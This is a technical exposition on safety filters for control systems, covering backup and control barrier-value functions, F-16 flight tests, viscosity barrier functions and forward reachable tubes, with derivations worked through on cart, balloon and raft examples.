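A safety filter can intervene unnecessarily even when its certified set is large. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated robot in a corridor. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through it, faster than the robot can move, and the backup manoeuvre is to retreat into a side pocket. The backup barrier left the proposed action unchanged in only 28.8% of time steps, and the robot never reached its goal. An algorithm called gatekeeper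 looks for the longest time the robot can follow its own plan before it must switch to the backup. It left the action unchanged in 87.5% of steps, and the robot reached its goal. The barrier method intervened more often because it judges each action by its effect on an immediate retreat, even when the robot could safely continue and retreat later.

### Flight tests on an F-16

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe using a backup barrier on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. As far as they know, it was the first barrier-based controller to fly on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Their model has eight state variables and two inputs, roll rate and load factor, which is the force on the pilot in multiples of gravity (g). The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn.

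Applying the barrier inequality to a backup barrier requires the gradient of h, and computing how a simulated manoeuvre responds to small changes in the starting state becomes expensive with many variables. Singletary and colleagues avoid this by blending the pilot's command with the backup command:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h)).

Here β is a positive constant. On the boundary, where h = 0, λ is 1 and the aircraft follows the backup manoeuvre, which keeps it in the safe set. Far inside the set, λ is close to zero and the pilot is in control.

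The team completed 14 test points in five flights from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. The pilot tried to break the limits, which required the aircraft to keep its load factor between 0.2 and 4 g, stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and not cross a geofence marking the edge of a forbidden airspace. In one test the pilot flew straight at the geofence. The system banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the boundary, then resisted about 25 seconds of commands to roll towards it. In another, the pilot tried several times in ten minutes to break a combination of limits. The aircraft never crossed the geofence or an altitude limit.

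The load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the system capped only the commanded load factor, and the aircraft's response overshot the command. The simplified model did not predict this overshoot and did not include wind, so the mathematical guarantee covers the model and not the aircraft.

When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits, λ fluctuated and the aircraft bobbed up and down. A blending function that reduced the pilot's authority more sharply would have damped this motion, but the team chose to leave the pilot more control. The system also began to intervene well above the altitude floor. Singletary and colleagues suggest improving the backup manoeuvre or retuning λ to give the pilot more room.

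## Control barrier-value functions

The optimal control for V stops the cart long before the wall. A barrier function lets the cart approach the wall at a limited rate, but an engineer has to find the function first. In 2021, Choi and colleagues combined the two methods by changing the payoff of the reachability game. They call the resulting value function a control barrier-value function (CBVF). An engineer can compute it the same way as V. It has the same safe set, and its optimal controls obey a barrier inequality.

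### A payoff that grows over time

V records the smallest margin l along a trajectory, whether the system meets it now or much later. The CBVF multiplies each margin by a factor that starts at 1 and grows exponentially:

B(x, t) = min over ξ of max over u(·) of min over t ≤ s ≤ 0 of e^(γ(s − t))·l(x(s)).

The engineer chooses the constant γ, and setting γ = 0 gives V. A larger γ gives later margins more weight, so a slow approach to failure no longer lowers the score. For example, suppose l falls from 8 to 6 over two time units. With γ = 0, the final margin counts as 6, but with γ = 0.2 it counts as 6·e^0.4 ≈ 8.95, which is more than the original 8.

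B cannot exceed l, because the minimum includes the current margin. Hirsch and colleagues explain that B equals l if some control can keep the margin at or above l(x)·e^(−γ(s − t)) throughout the horizon. A barrier inequality with decay rate γ guarantees the same lower bound.

Hirsch and colleagues also extend the definition to other limits on decay, for systems without disturbances and with l non-negative. Let β(r, τ) be what remains after a time τ of a quantity that starts at r and decays at the rate α. Over a horizon of length T, they define B by

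β(B, T) = max over u(·) of min over 0 ≤ τ ≤ T of β(l(x(τ)), T − τ).

Each margin decays over the remaining time, so margins from different times can be compared. If α(r) = γr, then β(r, τ) = r·e^(−γτ), and multiplying both sides by e^(γT) gives the exponential definition. Another choice is α(r) = r²/10, which lets a value of 8 fall at a rate of up to 6.4 and a value of 2 at up to 0.4.

### The same safe set for every γ

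The exponential factor is always positive, so the weighted margin always has the same sign as l. The controller can therefore guarantee a non-negative score in the new game exactly when it can in the old one. Choi and colleagues conclude that the states with B(x, t) ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set for the horizon, whatever the value of γ.

The size of the factor gives a more precise comparison. Over a horizon of length T, it lies between 1 and e^(γT). If the smallest margin on a trajectory is 3, the smallest weighted margin is therefore between 3 and 3e^(γT). The same bounds apply to the values of the two games, so

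V ≤ B ≤ e^(γT)·V where V ≥ 0, and e^(γT)·V ≤ B ≤ V where V < 0.

So B and V are zero at the same states. The upper factor grows without limit as the horizon gets longer, which is a problem when the horizon is infinite.

### Where the term γB comes from

As with V, dynamic programming splits the horizon after a short time δ. The value at the new state, B(x(t + δ), t + δ), uses a factor that starts again at 1. In the original game the factor has already grown to e^(γδ) by then, so the later value needs this extra multiplier:

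B(x, t) = min over ξ of max over u(·) of min{ smallest e^(γ(s − t))·l(x(s)) for t ≤ s ≤ t + δ, e^(γδ)·B(x(t + δ), t + δ) }.

When δ is small, e^(γδ) is close to 1 + γδ, and B(x(t + δ), t + δ) is close to B + δ(∂B/∂t + ∇B·f). Their product is close to B + δ(∂B/∂t + ∇B·f + γB). Subtracting B and dividing the rate by δ, as in the derivation for V, gives

0 = min{ l(x) − B(x, t), ∂B/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇B·f(x, u, d) + γB(x, t) },

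with B(x, 0) = l(x). The only new term is γB.

A shorter derivation uses Choi and colleagues' observation that computing the CBVF is an ordinary reachability problem with a constraint function that changes over time. The function W = e^(γt)·B is the value function for the margin e^(γs)·l, so the controller can keep W from falling. Since W changes at the rate e^(γt)(dB/dt + γB), the controller can keep dB/dt at or above −γB.

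Choi and colleagues prove that B has bounded slopes and is the only viscosity solution of the new inequality. Part of the proof uses a smooth function φ that touches B from above at one point. Suppose that, with φ in place of B, the second expression in the minimum were −θ for some θ > 0. The disturbance could then make e^(γδ)·φ end at least θδ/2 below its starting value, whatever the controller did. Since B lies on or below φ nearby, e^(γδ)·B would end at least as low. The dynamic programming equation would then make B at least θδ/2 smaller than itself, which is impossible. The tests for the other expression and for functions that touch B from below use similar contradictions.

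A grid solver for V can compute B with one extra term, γB. For the cart at p = 2 and v = 2, B starts at l = 8, with slopes of −1 in p and 0 in v. With γ = 0.2, the first step of length 0.1 changes B by 0.1 × (−2 + 1.6), to 7.96. With γ = 0.5, the step gives 8.2, which the solver resets to 8 because B cannot exceed l.

### Which inputs are optimal

In every state where B has a gradient, some input satisfies

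∂B/∂t + min over d of ∇B·f(x, u, d) + γB ≥ 0.

If B ≥ 0 and the controller always uses such inputs, B remains at or above B(x, t)·e^(−γ(s − t)), by the same argument as for a barrier function. The system therefore stays safe until the horizon ends.

Whether B equals l affects how much choice of input this leaves. Where B = l, the present margin determines the score, and Choi and colleagues show that every input satisfying the inequality is optimal. The margin may then fall at a rate up to γl, whereas under the optimal control for V it does not fall.

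Where B < l, the second expression in the variational inequality must be zero. The best input then satisfies the barrier inequality with equality and any worse input violates it, so the controller can choose only among the best inputs.

If the inputs and disturbances enter the dynamics linearly, the inequality is linear in u, and a small optimization program can find the allowed input closest to the proposed one. Choi and colleagues prove that this program has a solution wherever B has a gradient, even with limited inputs. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) applies this set of allowed inputs to systems whose state is only partly observed.

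### The cart's values

For the cart, full braking gives the largest margin at every later moment. B is therefore the smallest value over time of

e^(γτ)·(10 − p − vτ + τ²/2).

This product falls while the cart's speed is greater than γ times its distance from the wall, and rises while the speed is smaller. At p = 2 and v = 2 with γ = 0.2, the speed is 2 and γ times the distance is 1.6, so the product falls at first. After about 0.61 time units of braking, the speed is 1.39 and the distance is 6.97, so the speed equals γ times the distance. The product is then 6.97·e^0.121 ≈ 7.87, which is the value of B for any longer horizon.

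With γ = 0.5, the speed of 2 is already less than 0.5 × 8 = 4. The product never falls below its starting value, so B = l = 8. With γ = 0, B = V = 6.

The next table compares how fast B changes under three inputs with the lowest rate that the barrier inequality allows, −γB.

| γ | B | Lowest allowed rate | Full braking | Coasting | Full acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
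| 0.2 | 7.87 | −1.57 | −1.57 | −2.26 | −2.94 |
| 0.5 | 8 | −4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

At γ = 0.2, this CBVF allows only full braking in this state, so it restricts the cart as much as V does. At γ = 0.5, it allows every input. The change happens at γ = 0.25, where γ times the distance equals the speed. No value of γ gives an intermediate restriction in this state.

The same rule holds in other states as long as γv ≤ 1. The switch lies on the line

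v = γ(10 − p).

On or below the line, full braking keeps the speed at or below γ times the distance, so B = l. There, l changes at rate −v, which does not depend on u, and every input satisfies the condition. Above the line, B < l and only full braking satisfies it.

With γ = 1/3, this line is the boundary of the hand-made barrier from the previous section, and the condition γv ≤ 1 gives the barrier's speed limit of 3. The hand-made barrier certifies no states beyond the line, while the CBVF certifies every state up to the stopping parabola but requires full braking there.

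For faster carts, the switch comes before the line. With γ = 1 and v = 2, the line is at p = 8, on the edge of the safe set, but B drops below l at about p = 7.58. At that point l = 2.42 and is falling at a rate of 2, which is less than γl, but even full braking could not keep l above 2.42·e^(−τ) later on.

A very large γ leaves the cart unrestricted almost up to the boundary. Whenever V is at least 1/(2γ²), B equals l and the filter allows every input. For γ = 10 this threshold is 0.005, so a cart at speed 2 can coast at least until it is 0.005 units short of p = 8. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since here B stays equal to l until the cart is about four billionths of a unit short of p = 8. The filter requires full braking only from that point.

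### Two simulated systems

Choi and colleagues first tested the CBVF on a system much like the cart, with the acceleration limited to between −0.5 and 0.5. A disturbance could shift the position's rate of change by up to 0.2 in either direction. They computed B over a horizon of 5 for γ = 0, 0.2 and 0.5. A simple controller steered the system from position 3 and velocity −1 towards a target, and the filter replaced any input that violated the barrier inequality.

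Larger values of γ let B fall further, and the system reached its target with γ = 0.5. In another test, the system started at position 4 with velocity 1.5 and stayed within the constraint set with no disturbance, with a constant disturbance of 0.1 and with the worst possible disturbance.

The other system was a Dubins car, a model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its turning rate was limited to between −3 and 3, and γ was 10. The car had to drive round an obstacle to a goal. Choi and colleagues compared their filter with a least-restrictive one, which doesn't change the controller's input until V is close to zero and then applies the optimal control for V. They report that the car reached its goal within the horizon and that its control signal was smoother with the CBVF. They show individual trajectories but give no numerical measure of smoothness.

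### Is the control always smoother?

We can check this claim for the cart by calculation. Suppose the cart starts at p = 2 and v = 2, and its controller always proposes coasting. With a least-restrictive filter based on V, the input jumps once, from 0 to −1 at p = 8.

The CBVF with γ = 0.5 lets the cart coast to p = 6, where it reaches the line v = γ(10 − p). If the cart crosses the line, the filter applies full braking until the cart is back, then allows coasting, which takes it across again. A controller that updates at short intervals therefore keeps switching its input between 0 and −1. It brakes for a fraction γv of the time, which is almost constantly at first and about half the time once the speed has dropped to 1. The cart slows down gently on average, but its input is more jerky than with the least-restrictive filter.

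The switching occurs because u has no immediate effect on l. While B = l, the filter cannot restrict the cart gradually, and as soon as B < l it has to require full braking. If the input affected dl/dt, the inequality could tighten gradually as the system approached the switch. The claim of smoother control may therefore hold for particular systems and settings, but does not follow from the definition of the CBVF.

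Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) prove in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* that the filter can use a rate γ larger than the rate λ used to compute the value function, which avoids this problem for the cart. Where B ≥ 0, an input that keeps dB/dt at or above −λB also keeps it at or above −γB, so the filter always has an allowed input. At B = 0 both limits are zero, so the restriction on the boundary stays the same.

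With λ = 0, the value function is V, and the filter for a moving cart allows

u ≤ γV/v − 1.

This limit changes gradually with the state. With γ = 0.5, the cart coasts from p = 2 to p = 4, where V = 4 and the limit reaches zero. Braking then increases slowly to about half strength and eases off as the cart approaches the wall.

| Filter | Coasts until | Input afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive, based on V | p = 8 | Full braking until the cart stops |
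| CBVF with γ = 0.5 | p = 6 | Rapid switching between coasting and full braking |
| V with γ = 0.5 in the filter | p = 4 | Gradual braking, up to about half strength |

The smooth filter starts braking earliest. A larger γ would let the cart coast further, as in the previous section, but the cart would then have to brake harder.

### Safety until a deadline

A finite-horizon CBVF only has to keep the system safe until time 0, so it can allow actions that would be unsafe over an infinite horizon. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this with the Dubins car by comparing a filter that used the CBVF with the remaining time to one that used the infinite-horizon V as a barrier function. V has kinks for this car, but the simulated trajectory did not pass through any.

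The car with the CBVF filter avoided the obstacles and reached its goal before the deadline. The infinite-horizon filter also kept the car safe, but the car could not reach the goal because the filter allowed only movements after which the car could stay safe forever. Choi and colleagues suggest the finite-horizon version for systems that switch operating modes at the goal, such as a walking robot that has to stay safe only until its next phase begins.

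Such a filter can leave the cart unable to stay safe after the deadline. At p = 8 and v = 2, permanent safety requires full braking. But if only half a time unit remains and γ = 2, B equals l and the filter allows every input. Even under full acceleration, the cart gets no further than p = 9.125 before the deadline. However, it then has a speed of 2.5 and can no longer stop before the wall, so something other than the filter must make the next phase safe.

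The filter also needs B and its time derivative for each remaining time, so the engineer must store a series of grids rather than one. A fixed infinite-horizon function would need less storage and give permanent safety, but it may not exist in a usable form.

### What goes wrong over an infinite horizon

In *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Robust Control Invariance and Discount Factors* (2023), an earlier version of their article on forward reachability, Choi, Lee and colleagues compare shrinking, constant and growing payoffs on a system with one state variable. The state x is at least zero and changes at the rate x + u, where u lies between −1 and 1. The system fails when x > 2, and l is 2 − x, with a minimum of −2.

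Any state up to x = 1 is safe, because the input u = −x keeps it still. Above 1, x rises even with u = −1 and eventually passes 2, so the maximal safe set is [0, 1]. For γ = 2, we can work out all three values exactly.

| Payoff at time t | Value for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | Value for 1 < x < 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, e^(−2t)·l | 0 | −(x − 1)²/4 |
| Constant, l | 2 − x | −2 |
| Growing, e^(2t)·l | 2 − x | −∞ |

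Like the discounted margins considered earlier, the shrinking payoff gives a value of zero throughout the safe set. The value's slope there is also zero, so a filter cannot use it to determine which inputs to forbid. The corresponding inequality contains −γV instead of +γV, so it does not match a barrier inequality.

The constant payoff gives useful slopes inside the safe set, but the value jumps from 1 to −2 at the set's edge. The growing payoff matches the barrier inequality but makes this jump infinite, because just above x = 1 the margin eventually reaches −2 and stays there while the factor multiplying it keeps growing.

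The jump can make a filter unsafe. At x = 0.99 the value is 1.01, for both the constant and the growing payoff. With γ = 2, the barrier inequality allows the value to fall at a rate of up to 2.02. Under u = 1, x rises at a rate of 1.99, which satisfies the inequality, but the system soon crosses x = 1 and can no longer avoid failure. A barrier function protects the boundary because its value there is zero, whereas the value here is 1.

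As with V, the infinite-horizon equation can also have several solutions. For a system that never moves and whose margin l is always positive, the equation for the growing payoff reduces to

0 = min{ l − B, γB }.

Both B = l and B = 0 satisfy it, although only B = l is the value of the game.

The difficulties are milder for the cart. Its values remain finite because, in the model, a cart that passes the wall under full braking eventually comes back. At p = 8 and v = 3, V is −2.5, while B is about −14.8 for γ = 0.5 and −124 for γ = 1. But just inside the boundary, the slope of B in p is about −e^(γv). For v = 2, this is −7.4 when γ = 1 and almost −500 million when γ = 10, which is too steep for any ordinary grid to represent.

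Tonkens and colleagues therefore use growing payoffs only for finite-time problems. For permanent safety, they compute V with λ = 0 and apply a positive γ only in the filter. This works for the cart, because its V is continuous and zero on the boundary, but not for the one-variable example, where V itself jumps at x = 1.

Hirsch and colleagues expect that, if B converges as the horizon grows, its limit will satisfy the barrier inequality in the viscosity sense, even where the limit has kinks. They leave a precise proof to future work. Choi and colleagues (2023) instead look backwards along trajectories, which keeps the term +γV while the payoff shrinks the further back in time it lies.

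## Non-differentiable barrier functions and forward reachability

The barrier inequality contains the gradient of h, so it has no obvious meaning where h has a kink. Kinks are hard to avoid because many maximal safe sets have corners. If there is a second wall behind the cart, at p = 0, the cart's maximal safe set has two corners. When v ≥ 0, the cart is safe if p ≥ 0 and p + v²/2 ≤ 10. These two boundaries meet at p = 0 and v ≈ 4.47, where the cart is touching the rear wall and can only just stop at the front one. The other corner is the mirror image, at p = 10 and v ≈ −4.47.

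A classical barrier function cannot certify all of this set. The definition in *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) requires the gradient of h to be nonzero wherever h = 0, and *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) states the safety guarantee under the same condition. This condition makes the boundary h = 0 a smooth curve or surface with no corners.

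In *Viscosity CBFs*, Hirsch and colleagues remark that no classical barrier function can certify an open square, which is a square without its edges. This is true only if the definition of a barrier function includes the gradient condition, and theirs does not. Without that condition, a counterexample is the function that equals (yz(1 − y)(1 − z))² inside the unit square, with coordinates y and z, and zero outside. It is differentiable everywhere and positive exactly on the open square, so it certifies the square for a point that can stand still.

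### Why almost everywhere is not enough

Requiring the inequality only where h has a gradient does not guarantee safety, even when the slopes of h are bounded and the gradient therefore exists at almost every state.

Suppose a balloon sinks at speed 0.5 into a V-shaped valley and can steer sideways at speeds up to 1. Its height is y, its distance from the centre line is |s|, and it must stay above the slopes, so y ≥ |s|. Take h = y − |s|. Off the centre line, the balloon can steer towards the centre at full speed, which makes h rise at a rate of 0.5, so the barrier inequality holds at every state where h has a gradient. But the balloon sinks whatever the controller does, so it always hits the ground. Steering towards the centre only brings it to the kink at s = 0, where h falls at a rate of at least 0.5.

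*Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) points out that a trajectory can stay on a kink for some time, as the balloon does. It therefore requires the inequality to hold for every generalized gradient. At a kink, these are all the weighted averages of the neighbouring gradients. On the centre line, one of these averages has no sideways slope, and the inequality fails for it when h is small.

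Choosing one of the neighbouring gradients can also be unsafe. In *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions*, Kamaldar (2026) considers a point that can move in any direction but must keep both coordinates non-negative, with h equal to the smaller coordinate. At the origin, a filter that uses only the gradient of the first coordinate allows the point to move straight down and out of the set. Kamaldar proves that a sufficiently regular controller keeps the set invariant if it satisfies the inequality for every constraint whose value is within a fixed margin of the smallest. If h is instead the larger of two constraint values, satisfying the inequality for one of them is enough.

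Requiring every generalized gradient to satisfy the inequality can be too strict for such a maximum. In the earlier boat example, V has an upward-opening kink when the rock is straight ahead. When the centre of the rock is 1.5 ahead, V is 0.125. Steering to either side at full speed keeps V constant, but the average of the two gradients has no sideways slope and gives a rate of change of −1.5. The inequality then fails for any γ below 12, although the boat can avoid the rock.

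*Predictive Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions and its Application to Time-Varying Constraints* (2025) instead uses the Dini derivative, which measures how h changes in the direction the system moves. This gives the right answer for both the boat and the balloon, but the definition assumes h has bounded slopes on bounded regions.

### The barrier guarantee

Hirsch and colleagues start from what a barrier function is supposed to achieve. As before, β(r, t) is what remains after a time t of a quantity that starts at r and decays at the rate α. A continuous function h provides the barrier guarantee if, for every state x with h(x) > 0 and every θ with 0 ≤ θ < 1, some input signal gives

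h(x(t)) ≥ β(θ·h(x), t) for all t ≥ 0.

For α(r) = γr, the right-hand side is θ·h(x)·e^(−γt), which would be the classical lower bound if θ were 1. The factor θ allows for a small shortfall, because controllers may approach the best result without any attaining it.

The guarantee requires an input signal for each starting state, but not a Lipschitz continuous control law, because such a law may not exist. For example, suppose dx/dt = u, where u can only be −1 or 1, and h = 1 − x². A controller can keep x in the set where h ≥ 0 by switching between the two values. A Lipschitz continuous controller cannot switch, so it always uses the same value and eventually drives x out of the set.

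The guarantee covers only states with h > 0, because the boundary may not be safe. Hirsch and colleagues give the example of a point in the unit disc that cannot move horizontally and whose vertical speed must be either −1 or 1. The function h = 1 − y² − z², where y is the horizontal and z the vertical coordinate, satisfies the barrier inequality throughout the disc. But a point at the rightmost edge, (1, 0), must move up or down, and either direction takes it out of the disc immediately. Such cases do not arise if the inputs form a convex set and enter the dynamics linearly.

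### Testing a function from above

A viscosity barrier function is a continuous function h that passes the following test at every state with h(x) > 0. If a smooth function φ equals h at x and lies on or above h nearby, then

max over u of ∇φ(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

For the balloon, φ = y touches h = y − |s| from above along the whole centre line. φ falls at a rate of 0.5, so the test fails once α(h) is below 0.5. For the boat, no smooth function can touch the upward-opening kink from above, so the test imposes no condition there. This is reasonable because the boat can steer to either side. At a downward-opening kink, h is lower on both sides, and the system may have no way to stop h from falling.

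Where h is differentiable, the test reduces to the ordinary inequality. Every classical barrier function is therefore a viscosity barrier function, and every continuously differentiable viscosity barrier function is a classical one in Hirsch and colleagues' sense.

Their main example is a system with one state variable,

dx/dt = x + u(x + x³)/(1 + |x|),

where u lies between −1 and 1 and the system fails when |x| ≥ 1. The function h = 1 − |x| has a kink at x = 0, so it is not a classical barrier function. But the system cannot move at x = 0, so every φ passes the test there. Elsewhere the best input is u = −1, and h then falls at the rate h·x²/(1 + |x|). This is always less than h/2, so h is a viscosity barrier function for α(r) = γr whenever γ is at least 0.5.

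The infinite-horizon value function V is much less useful for this system. From any nonzero x, the state approaches the edge without reaching it, so the infimum of the margin over all time is zero. V is therefore 1 at x = 0 and 0 at all other safe states.

### Four equivalent descriptions

Hirsch and colleagues prove that the following statements are equivalent for a continuous, non-negative function h and a locally Lipschitz α, if there are no disturbances:

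- h is a viscosity barrier function.
- h is a viscosity solution of 0 = min{0, max over u of ∇h·f(x, u) + α(h)}.
- If h is used as the constraint function l, the CBVF equals h for every horizon.
- h provides the barrier guarantee.

Requiring h to be non-negative loses nothing, because replacing its negative values by zero affects neither the viscosity test nor the guarantee.

The viscosity test and the equation are almost the same condition. The minimum in the equation is never positive, so the test with functions that touch h from below always succeeds. The test with functions that touch h from above requires the minimum to be at least zero, which is the barrier inequality. The equation also applies where h = 0, which is the minimum value of h. Any smooth function that touches h from above at such a point also has a minimum there, so its gradient is zero and the inequality holds.

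Suppose B = l = h for every horizon. Then l − B and the time derivative are zero in the variational inequality for the CBVF, which leaves the equation above. Conversely, if h solves this equation, the function that equals h at every time solves the variational inequality with l = h. That inequality has only one viscosity solution with the right starting values, so the CBVF equals h.

Suppose the CBVF equals h for a horizon of one time unit. Then, for any θ below 1, some input signal keeps h above the decay curve starting at θ·h(x) for the whole unit. The signal can be chosen to leave some slack at the end, and the same argument then applies from the new state. Joining infinitely many of these signals gives one that satisfies the barrier guarantee forever.

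Conversely, suppose h provides the guarantee. For every θ below 1, some signal then keeps h(x(t)) at or above β(θ·h(x), t). If each value h(x(t)) decays under β for the rest of the horizon T, at least β(θ·h(x), T) remains. The CBVF is therefore at least θ·h(x) for every θ below 1, so it is at least h(x). It cannot be larger than h(x), because a CBVF never exceeds l.

An engineer can therefore test a proposed barrier function by using it as l and computing the CBVF. For the cart with one wall, l = 10 − p is 8 at p = 2 and v = 2, but the CBVF with γ = 0.2 is 7.87 there. Because the two values differ, 10 − p is not a viscosity barrier function for that decay rate.

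Hirsch and colleagues also prove that a non-negative h is a viscosity barrier function for every locally Lipschitz α exactly when the ordinary value function with l = h is the same for every horizon. If the infinite-horizon V is continuous, setting its negative values to zero gives a function with this property, because some control keeps V from falling by more than an arbitrarily small amount. V therefore certifies all states where V > 0, even if V is not differentiable everywhere.

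For the cart between two walls, let l be the distance to the nearer wall. When v ≥ 0, V is the smaller of p and 10 − p − v²/2, with a kink where the two are equal. Full braking never lowers p and keeps 10 − p − v²/2 constant, so V passes the test. It certifies the whole maximal safe set, corners included, except for the boundary.

### Combining barrier functions

The pointwise maximum of two viscosity barrier functions for the same α is also a viscosity barrier function. It certifies the union of their sets, consistent with the earlier result that a union of control invariant sets is control invariant. The pointwise minimum may not be a barrier function. For the balloon, y − s and y + s each satisfy the inequality, but they require steering in opposite directions, and their minimum is y − |s|, the function that failed earlier.

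The cart shows what an engineer can gain from a maximum. For a speed limit c, take

h_c = min{(10 − p)/c, c} − v.

Setting c = 3 gives the hand-made barrier with its speed limit built in, which certifies an area of 16.5. Adding the barrier with c = 1 lets a cart at speed 1 go as far as p = 9 instead of p = 7. Together the two barriers certify an area of 17.5, more than the 17.2 certified by the best single barrier of this kind.

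If viscosity barrier functions for the same α converge uniformly on bounded regions to a non-negative function, that function is also a viscosity barrier function for α. As we add barriers for more and more speed limits up to 3, their maximum approaches √(10 − p) − v for p between 1 and 10. The theorem applies once we set negative values to zero. The limit certifies an area of 21, the same as the backup barrier based on half-strength braking. The limit's slope becomes infinite at the wall, so a theory that requires bounded slopes would exclude it.

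The limit theorem also holds if each function in the sequence has its own dynamics, provided the dynamics converge in the same way as the functions. An engineer could therefore construct barriers for a series of improving models and obtain a barrier for the model to which the series converges.

### The unproved limit of the CBVF

Hirsch and colleagues expect the CBVF's infinite-horizon limit to be a viscosity barrier function and to certify the largest control invariant subset of the states where l > 0. These theorems do not prove that the limit is a viscosity barrier function, because the limit theorem starts from functions that are already barrier functions, while a finite-horizon CBVF satisfies an inequality that also contains its time derivative.

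Their one-variable example shows that the limit can be discontinuous. With l = 1 − |x| and γ = 0.5 or more, the CBVF equals l for every horizon. With a smaller γ, the payoff's exponential factor grows too slowly to offset the shrinking margin, so as the horizon grows the CBVF falls towards zero at every safe state except x = 0, where it stays at 1. The limit is therefore positive only at x = 0, and because it is discontinuous, it cannot be a viscosity barrier function. A precise theorem needs conditions that rule out such discontinuities.

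### Inevitable forward reachable tubes

In their work on forward reachability, Choi and colleagues avoid this limit by starting from a set C in which the system should be allowed to operate and asking which states must be added to it. The inevitable forward reachable tube of C contains the states that the system can reach only by passing through C. An ordinary forward reachable tube is usually much larger because it contains every state that some trajectory from C can reach.

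Suppose a raft drifts down a river at a speed the crew can set between 0.5 and 1.5, and C is the stretch from x = 0 to x = 1. A raft found downstream of C must have passed through C, so the tube consists of all positions with x > 0. This tube is also the smallest control invariant set that contains C, because the crew cannot stop the raft from drifting downstream.

With a disturbance, the controller looks for a way to have reached the state without passing through C, and the disturbance tries to prevent this. Let h_C be a bounded function that is positive exactly in the interior of C. Choi and colleagues define

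R(x) = max over ξ of min over u(·) of max over t ≤ 0 of e^(γt)·h_C(x(t)),

where x(t) is a trajectory that arrives at x at time 0. The weight e^(γt) shrinks towards the distant past, so R can never be negative. It is positive exactly in the tube of the interior of C.

The raft example uses h_C = x(1 − x), levelled off far from C to keep it bounded, and γ = 0.5. R equals h_C up to x ≈ 0.62 and then falls exponentially, to about 0.059 at x = 2. At the slowest speed, R falls at rate γR on the exponential stretch, so the barrier inequality holds with equality there.

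In general, R is the only viscosity solution of

0 = min{ R − h_C, max over u of min over d of ∇R·f(x, u, d) + γR }.

The second expression is the same as in the infinite-horizon equation for the CBVF. Without disturbances, it can be derived from the best way of arriving at a state. A short time δ before arriving, the system was at another state. Everything in that state's past is now δ further back, and its weight is multiplied by e^(−γδ), so R cannot have fallen faster than the rate γR on the way.

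The shrinking weight also removes the problems of the infinite-horizon CBVF. R is bounded between zero and the largest value of h_C, and it is continuous because the distant past contributes little to it. Its slopes are bounded if γ is greater than the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, which limits how fast neighbouring trajectories separate.

Uniqueness follows from dynamic programming. Looking back over a further time T multiplies the largest difference between any two candidate functions by at most e^(−γT), or about 0.14 when γ = 2 and T = 1. This step leaves solutions unchanged, so any two solutions must be equal. For the same reason, the computation converges to R from any bounded and uniformly continuous starting function.

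### Every robust barrier function is a value function

Choi and colleagues call a differentiable h a robust barrier function if it satisfies the inequality under the worst disturbance. They prove that if h satisfies the inequality with decay rate γ and is used as h_C, then R = max{0, h}.

Without disturbances, the result follows from two bounds. R is at least h(x) because the maximum over time includes t = 0. The opposite bound comes from following the system backwards from x with inputs that satisfy the barrier inequality. Along this trajectory, e^(γt)·h never falls as time moves forward, so its earlier values are at most h(x). The controller can therefore keep the score from exceeding h(x). With disturbances, the proof checks that max{0, h} solves the equation for R and then uses the uniqueness of the solution.

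This result is called inverse optimality because it starts from a function and finds a game whose optimal value is that function. Where R is differentiable, any input that satisfies the barrier inequality is optimal in this game. A filter based on a barrier function can therefore be understood as an optimal strategy in a reachability game, even if the engineer guessed the function.

R itself is a robust barrier function if it is continuously differentiable inside the tube, but it often has kinks. The equation for R nevertheless leads to a way of constructing differentiable barriers. A supersolution is a function Q that satisfies

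Q ≥ h_C and max over u of min over d of ∇Q·f(x, u, d) + γQ ≥ 0

wherever Q ≥ 0. Choi and colleagues prove that any continuously differentiable supersolution is a valid barrier function whose set contains the whole tube, although their definition of a barrier also requires a nonzero gradient near the boundary. Using Q instead of h_C in the game can only raise the score, and inverse optimality shows that the score is then max{0, Q}. So Q is at least as large as R wherever either is positive.

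### Leaks at the corners

Choi and colleagues prove that if the tube has a smooth boundary, it is the smallest robustly control invariant set containing C. If the boundary has corners, the system may be unable to stay inside the tube. They show this with an example that uses the cart's dynamics but has no walls.

| Initial set | Smooth boundary | Control invariant | Its tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | Yes | No | Larger, and not control invariant |
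| Region bounded by five parabolas and part of the p axis | No | Yes | Larger than the set itself |
| Region between two parabolas | No | Yes | The interior of the set |
| Region bounded by parabolas and circular arcs | Yes | Yes | The interior of the set |

We can calculate the leak for a disc of radius 4 around p = 0 and v = 0. To the right of the disc, the tube contains moving carts with

p + v²/2 < 8.5 and p − v²/2 < 4.

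A cart outside the first limit could have been braking all the way from a state above the disc, and one outside the second could have accelerated from rest at a position to the right of the disc, so neither need have passed through the disc. The two curves meet at a corner, p = 6.25 and v ≈ 2.12. A cart there leaves the tube even under full braking and comes to rest at p = 8.5. The same happens in mirror image at the opposite corner, p = −6.25 and v ≈ −2.12.

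The barrier inequality for R describes how the system could have arrived at a state, whereas safety depends on where it can go next. At a corner of the boundary, unlike on a smooth part, an input that brings the system in from outside can also carry it out again. The viscosity test reflects this difference, because R has to satisfy the barrier inequality only for smooth functions that touch it from below, while Hirsch and colleagues test with functions that touch from above. No smooth function can touch a downward-opening kink from below, so the balloon's function y − |s| would pass the test for R. The region above the valley's slopes is its own tube, yet the balloon cannot stay in it.

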